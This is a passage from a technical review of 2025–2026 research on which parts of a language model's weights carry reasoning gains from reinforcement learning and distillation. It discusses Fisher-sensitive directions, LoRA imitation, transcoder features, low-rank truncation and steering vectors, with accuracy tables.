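These scores roughly match or exceed those of the trained models. Judging from the AIME 2024 figures for DAPO, answers were roughly 3,600 tokens long, so the base model could write over 90% of a fairly long solution if the trained model chose the rest. In the opposite test, replacing about 10% of the DAPO model's tokens with the base model's choices lowered its score from 44.8% to below 8.5%. In both tests, accuracy changed gradually as the team allowed more substitutions.

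Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) changed token probabilities at many more positions than reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) did, and these changes were spread throughout the answer. Many thinking models first learned to write long reasoning through SFT, so the sparse changes from RLVR may reflect how a model refines a strategy more than how it acquires one.

Changing few tokens also doesn't necessarily mean changing few weights. The trained model used its whole network to choose the token at each of those 280 positions, and the small push that would explain its choices could still come from changes in every layer. Akgül and colleagues therefore trained a rank-32 LoRA to copy each trained model's token probabilities on 100 problems. The LoRA changed only the attention matrices, and its trainable parameters numbered less than 0.5% of the base model's weights, yet it matched the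 trained models on GSM8K and MATH-500.

That LoRA was trained to copy a finished model. Akgül and colleagues also trained without one, using a few hundred of the base model's own attempts at a few dozen problems. Their method, ReasonMaxxer, makes the choices from successful attempts more probable and those from failed attempts less probable, but only where the base model was uncertain. After minutes of training on a single GPU, it matched or exceeded full reinforcement learning on six mathematics tests, across three model families.

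## Which part of a full training change carries the reasoning

Researchers can also test separate parts of a change that ordinary training has already made. They either remove one part from the trained model, to see whether the behaviour depends on it, or add only that part to the original model, to see whether it is enough to produce the behaviour. The answer varies with the effect they measure. Training can switch on a way of reasoning the model already had, make its text look like thinking, or make more of its answers correct, and these effects don't all come from the same part of the change.

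### One direction that switches thinking on

Lin, Fang and Yan (2026), in *Steepest Paths First*, studied Qwen3-0.6B, a small model that can answer with or without thinking. They suppressed its thinking by starting each reply with an empty thinking block, then looked for the direction with the highest Fisher information, the one to which the model's outputs are most sensitive. They found it using only the model's own answers, without rewards or correct solutions.

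About 0.001% of the weights, roughly 6,000 out of 596 million, account for half of this direction's squared length. Most of these weights are in the feed-forward parts of early layers. Lin and colleagues shifted the weights along this direction in a single step, as far as 40 steps of reinforcement learning had moved them along it. Accuracy on held-out MATH problems rose by 13.8 points, and answers became 4.2 times as long. Random shifts of the same length changed accuracy by about one point. If a typical weight is about 0.02, the shift was roughly 0.005% of the length of the model's weight vector, about 1,500 times smaller than the relative distance between the two smaller Qwen models.

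The shift makes reflective words more likely and makes both the answer box and the end of the reply less likely, so the model works for longer before it gives an answer. When Lin and colleagues lowered only the probability of ending the reply, most of the extra text came after the first answer and accuracy didn't improve. Doubling the shift made many replies so long that they hit the 8,192-token limit, and accuracy fell.

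All this would be remarkable in a model that had never learned to think at length, but Qwen had already trained this one to do so. On 250 of the harder MATH problems, switching the thinking mode back on raised the untrained model's score about as much as 100 steps of reinforcement learning did:

| Qwen3-0.6B | Accuracy | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, thinking suppressed | 25.8% | 762 |
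| Untrained, thinking allowed | 61.4% | 6,407 |
| Trained, thinking suppressed | 62.9% | 3,577 |
| Trained, thinking allowed | 68.6% | 4,776 |

The models had up to 16,000 tokens with thinking allowed and 8,000 with it suppressed. Suppression may also be incomplete. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) found that Qwen3-8B still averaged 4,062 tokens on AIME 2024 in non-thinking mode, compared with 11,394 in thinking mode.

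Similar shifts lengthened the answers of Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek's distilled Llama model, both with thinking suppressed, and raised their accuracy by 5.7 and 8.4 points. These gains are probably somewhat too high, because Lin and colleagues chose the size of each shift on the same problems they used to measure accuracy. The direct model Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct has an equally sensitive direction, but it mainly controls the format of the model's answers. Shifting the weights towards longer answers broke the format, while shifting them the other way shortened the answers and raised accuracy by 3.5 points.

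So the most sensitive direction seems to release whatever habit the prompt suppresses. It can produce long reasoning only if earlier training instilled that habit, and the experiment does not show how much of the network that training had to change.

### What the rest of the change adds

Forty steps of reinforcement learning raised the small Qwen model's accuracy by 26.4 points, about twice as much as the single shift. Lin and colleagues split this change into the movement along six highly sensitive directions and everything else, and tested each part alone. The accuracies below are averages over three training runs, except in the first two rows:

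| Version of Qwen3-0.6B, thinking suppressed | Accuracy | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 44.0% | 577–586 |
| One shift along the most sensitive direction | 57.8% | 2,465 |
| Only the six directions | 59.7% | 2,347–3,626 |
| Everything except the six directions | 51.5% | 699–970 |
| Both parts | 69.7% | 2,397–3,032 |
| Ordinary training | 70.4% | 2,395–2,964 |
| Training with the six directions blocked | 59.6% | 1,070–2,320 |

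Inserting only the six directions gave 15.7 of the 26.4 points and nearly all of the extra length. Removing them from the trained model left a gain of 7.5 points and much shorter answers. When Lin and colleagues added the remainder to the six directions, it contributed another 8.3 to 11.7 points, depending on the run.

That second contribution matters most for the argument about a global change, because the remainder is spread over a huge number of weights. Between steps 20 and 60, 99.9% of the 32-bit weights changed, but 79% of their bf16 copies stayed the same. When Lin and colleagues repeatedly erased the changes hidden by rounding, by resetting the 32-bit weights to their rounded values, accuracy on held-out problems ended up two to three points lower. Not every spread-out change helped, however. Adding a remainder from training with shuffled rewards to the six directions lowered accuracy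 by 4.7 to 7.2 points.

The remainder also matters relatively more in models that have less suppressed thinking to release. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has no thinking mode to switch on or off, the remainder alone gained 3.3 to 4.4 points, while the six directions alone gained 1.3 to 2.4.

The two parts depend on each other only a little for accuracy. In Qwen3-0.6B, their separate gains add up to 23.2 points, and together they gave 25.7. The extra gain from combining them varied between runs and was absent in one.

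Recovery from errors is better evidence of coordination. Lin and colleagues took 193 partly written solutions, changed one digit in the last step of each, and let the models continue. The untrained model reached the right answer in 8.8% of cases, and a shift along the most sensitive direction raised this to at most 17.9%. After 100 steps of reinforcement learning, the figure was 43% to 53%. In two of the runs at step 40, the six directions and the remainder together improved recovery by 5.4 and 6.6 points more than the sum of their separate effects. Longer reasoning gives the model more opportunity to correct a mistake, and the remainder apparently makes it better at using that opportunity.

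A model may not need to get better at detecting mistakes when it learns to reason. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, planted arithmetic errors in solutions and trained simple classifiers to detect them from the internal vectors of an Olmo 2 model with one billion weights. The classifiers worked about equally well at all 13 checkpoints of the model's reinforcement learning. This fits the idea that a small change can be enough to improve reasoning when a model already distinguishes right from wrong steps. But the model's first-try accuracy on GSM8K rose only from 58.0% to 61.3%, so there was little improvement to explain. The study also did not remove or insert anything in the model, so it does not show that the model uses the information the classifiers detected.

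The last row of the table shows why a removal test can't establish what training had to change. Removing the six directions from the trained model eliminates most of the extra length in its answers. But when Lin and colleagues blocked movement along those directions from the start of training, the model still gained 15.6 points on average and gave longer answers, through changes along the remaining directions.

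Rounding can also distort removal tests. Suppose training moves a model by 1 along a sensitive direction, partly through tiny changes to many weights, and rounding to bf16 keeps only 0.64 of that movement. If a researcher subtracts the full 1 before rounding, the subtraction changes a few weights by enough that rounding preserves it. The model ends up at −0.36, so the subtraction has pushed it in the opposite direction rather than just undoing the training change.

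When Lin and colleagues subtracted the six directions from the 32-bit weights, accuracy on their development problems was 45.7%, almost the same as the untrained model's 45.5%. When they made sure the rounded weights had no movement left along the six directions, accuracy was 53.8%. From the first test alone, a researcher would have concluded that the rest of the training change was useless.

### Text that looks like thinking

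In *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) studied models that learned to write like a thinking model without getting better at mathematics. They trained three direct models with 0.5 to 1 billion weights on solutions from three pairs of teachers, including the smaller Qwen pair, for a total of nine combinations. Each training run added a rank-16 LoRA to the attention and feed-forward matrices. They also averaged the weights of the direct and thinking teachers in each pair in different proportions, and looked for output directions that the students' changes shared as long as the teacher still thought.

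They found five to eight such directions out of 16 in a typical matrix. Removing them from students of the pure thinking teachers eliminated most words like "wait" and "recheck". These are the shares of such words that remained, averaged over the three students:

| What the researchers removed | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B as teacher | Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 as teacher | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B as teacher |
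|---|---|---|---|
| Shared directions | 3.3% | 3.2% | 4.2% |
| Strongest directions of the change | 28% | 6% | 11% |
| Random directions within the change | 29% | 4% | 24% |
| Strongest directions outside the shared ones | 68% | 51% | 118% |

For the Qwen teacher, removing random directions of the same total size has practically the same effect as removing the shared ones. The shared directions hold 47% to 72% of the squared size of the change, so they are not a small module, and removing that much of almost any training change would undo a large part of it. The evidence that the choice of directions matters is better for the other two teachers, though for the Llama teacher it is clear in only one of the three students.

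It is hard to call any of this reasoning, because the students were less accurate after training. Averaged over the nine combinations, they solved 26.9% of 200 MATH-500 problems before training and 13.9% after it. Many of the trained students' answers ran on until they hit the length limit. Removing the shared directions raised their accuracy to 24.7% and cut the average answer from 4,820 tokens to 1,075.

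Kim and colleagues also added the shared directions from students of the thinking teachers to students of the direct teachers. At normal strength, this hardly increased the number of reflective words early in the answer for the two DeepSeek teachers. At double strength, it raised the number to about the level of the thinking teachers' students or above. But the models then finished only 13.5% of their answers with the first teacher and 0.1% with the other two, down from between 83% and 95%. Inserting the whole change at similar strength had much the same effect. The students that supplied the directions finished only 37% of their own answers.

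Researchers can also separate hesitation from accuracy in a model that reasons well. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the reasoning model DeepSeek trained from it. The researchers kept the reasoning model's attention matrices and embeddings, restored the base model's feed-forward parts, and trained about 229,000 small units called features to make up the difference. Each feature responds to a particular pattern in a layer's input and adds a fixed vector to the output. Only a few are active at any token, so researchers can inspect what each one responds to.

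Without these features, the combined model's reasoning was barely longer than the base model's, and its answers were only slightly more accurate. The changes to attention and embeddings are therefore not enough by themselves, even though they include the enlarged attention output matrices that He and Cao suspected were the cause of long outputs in DeepSeek's distilled models. Wu and colleagues found the same asymmetry when they averaged only attention or only feed-forward weights.

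Hu and colleagues traced hesitation to about 5,600 features, or 2.5% of the total. Most of these make words like "wait" or "alternatively" more likely. The other 811 respond only to formatting marks around the user's message and at the start of the reply. Hu and colleagues tested both removal and insertion:

| Version | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|
| All features | 5.5 |
| Both groups removed | 0.5 |
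| Only the formatting features inserted | 0.2 |
| Only the hesitation features inserted | 1.5 |
| Both groups inserted | 5.5 |

Neither group does much alone, and together they restore the full rate and about three quarters of the length. This is real coordination, but between two small groups of features. (2.5% of the features is not 2.5% of the weights. Each feature in this model has about 7,200 numbers, so 5,600 of them contain about 40 million.)

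Removing both groups of features shortened answers by more than half without lowering accuracy on three of four tests. On the fourth, AIME 2025, accuracy fell from 26% to 20%. When Hu and colleagues suppressed the same features in the original thinking model, answers also became shorter, but accuracy fell somewhat more.

One example suggests why the model can do without so much of its hesitation. After the model had correctly worked out that the answer to an AIME problem was 70, its most likely next word was "Wait". Hu and colleagues traced the contributions to that word back through the network and found no trained feature that checked the answer or registered doubt. The hesitation features responded mostly to what the base model had already computed, which may include some checking.

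Most of the features that training added had no obvious connection to the structure of reasoning. Hu and colleagues had a language model sort them, and it classed 48% as general language, 37% as technical content and only 9% as related to reasoning. Removing the reasoning features shortened the average answer from 7,216 tokens to about 2,800 but lowered accuracy by only 2.9 points. Removing the general language features lowered accuracy by 2.7 points and shortened answers half as much. The accuracy gain seems to be spread across the features much more widely than habits such as saying "wait".

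### Keeping 1% of the directions

An improvement spread widely across the network might still have a simple form. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Rewiring for Exploration, Purification, and Model Merging*, report that they preserved the gains of reinforcement learning with as little as 0.58% of a model's parameters. They kept only the strongest directions in the singular value decomposition of the change to each matrix. They then expressed these in terms of the base model's singular directions and discarded whatever they couldn't express that way.

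The 0.58% figure is for DeepScaleR, a model with 1.5 billion weights, and amounts to about 9 million numbers. That matches 15 directions in each of the model's 196 attention and feed-forward matrices. The change is therefore small in rank and degrees of freedom, but it still affects every layer. Performance fell when Zhang and colleagues kept only the attention part of the change or only the feed-forward part.

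How many directions they had to keep varied with the starting point. Each score is an average over 32 attempts at every AIME 2024 problem:

| Trained model | Starting model | Directions kept | Score before training | Full change | Truncated change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR, 1.5B | distilled thinking model | 1% | 31.7% | 40.3% | 40.2% |
| Olmo 3.1 Think, 32B | thinking model | 1% | 74.5% | 79.6% | 78.9% |
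| Polaris, 4B | Qwen3-4B, with a thinking mode | 10% | 72.5% | 78.8% | 78.0% |
| Olmo 3.1 RL-Zero, 7B | base model | 30% | 22.1% | 50.2% | 49.0% |

Of the four models, only the last had to learn long reasoning during the training that Zhang and colleagues analyzed, and it needed 30% of the directions, though its base model had already seen reasoning traces in pretraining. The models also differ in size and training recipe, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the starting point. It still gives good reason not to quote 0.58% as the amount of change that reasoning requires, since DeepScaleR was already a thinking model before this training began.

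The length of training also seems to matter. JustRL, another model with 1.5 billion weights, went through more than 4,000 steps of reinforcement learning and scored about 52% on AIME 2024. When Zhang and colleagues projected the change from training onto the base model's directions, the score fell to about 43%, so the part they discarded evidently contributed to the model's performance.

For DeepScaleR, truncation alone explains most of the result. Keeping the same strongest directions without fitting them to the base model worked about as well on single attempts. The fitted version did better only when the models had many attempts at each problem. With 256 attempts, it solved 26 of the 30 problems, while the fully trained model solved 25. A difference of one problem is very little evidence that the discarded directions had been hurting the model's performance.

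Replacing the base model's directions with random ones still gave 36.7%, well over half of the gain. Several different small parts of the change may therefore each be enough for much of the improvement. Zhang and colleagues tested insertion, but they don't report what happens when only the other 99% of the directions remain. The strongest 1% can produce the gain, but without that test we don't know whether other parts can too.

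In *ReasonAny*, Yang and colleagues inserted parts of a thinking model's delta into Qwen2.5-7B, selecting individual weights by gradient size rather than selecting directions. With the 10% of weights that had the smallest gradients, the model scored 83.2% on GSM8K, but inserting weights with the largest gradients made it collapse. They conclude that reasoning is mainly in the low-gradient weights, which seems to contradict Lin and colleagues' result for highly sensitive directions.

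The score of 83.2% on short school problems may mean only that the insertion did no serious damage. Changing weights that barely affect the outputs leaves a model much as it was, and Kulkarni and colleagues found that the untrained Qwen2.5-7B could already score 88.0%. To show that the insertion transferred long reasoning, Yang and colleagues would need harder problems and a count of how often the model checks its work.

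### Rebuilding thinking models from their base models

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tried to reconstruct the effect of a weight change instead of dividing the change itself. They grouped the sentences in each thinking model's answers into 5 to 15 kinds, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. For each kind, they trained a vector that pushes the base model towards that behaviour when added at one layer, a little over a third of the way through the network.

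The base model then writes the answer while the thinking model reads along. Wherever the two disagree about the next token, the thinking model's internal state determines which vector to add. Venhoff and colleagues did this for nine pairs, measuring how much of the gap in accuracy the combination closed. Three of the thinking models come from the same base, Qwen2.5-32B, which makes them the fairest comparison. These are their scores on MATH500:

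| Thinking model | Training | Base model | Base model with vectors | Thinking model | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | reinforcement learning | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | distillation | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |
| QwQ-32B | SFT, then reinforcement learning | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14% |

Across three mathematics tests, the vectors closed about 76% of the gap for the four models trained purely by reinforcement learning. For the four distilled models, Venhoff and colleagues report 11%, although the results in their table average about 8%. The two smallest distilled models gained essentially nothing. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use behaviours it already has, while distillation teaches it new ones.

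The controls support the first half of that conclusion. For two of the reinforcement learning pairs, the full procedure closed about 77% of the gap on two tests. Choosing the kind of behaviour at random reduced this to 20–28%, and random vectors made the base model worse. The vectors must therefore contain something specific that the base model can use.

Some of what the vectors contain may be basic, though. Venhoff and colleagues measured 71.5% on GSM8K for the untrained Qwen2.5-7B, and 90.7% with the vectors. Kulkarni and colleagues reported 88.0% for the same model, which suggests that a better prompt would have closed most of that gap without the vectors.

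The experiment is also weaker evidence that reasoning is local than its use of single-layer vectors suggests. Venhoff and colleagues inserted the vectors into the base model, but a complete thinking model decided when to use them, and its training may have altered every layer. If reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to check or restart, the experiment still relied on the full network for that skill. The researchers also didn't remove anything from the thinking models to test whether those models rely on the same behaviours.

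The failure with distilled models is open to more than one reading. A teacher may well reason in ways that the student's base model cannot, and larger base models closed more of the gap, as they would if they already had more of the necessary behaviours. But the search for vectors may simply have missed good ones, as Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge. Length could have been a problem too. They report a limit of 2,048 tokens per answer, while the distilled model that Hu and colleagues studied averages about 4,000 on MATH500, so a base model that imitated such answers well would often have run out of room. (It is hard to see how the distilled models themselves could score above 93% on MATH500 within that limit, so it may not have applied to them.)

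Hu and colleagues' results fit only part of the claim about distillation. In their distilled model, hesitation relies largely on computations the base model already performs, so distillation need not build every behaviour from scratch. But most of the features that training added concern language and technical content, and removing them lowers accuracy. Distillation could be reusing the base model's ability to hesitate while changing how the model carries out the steps between hesitations. A few vectors for kinds of sentences would be unlikely to reproduce that change.
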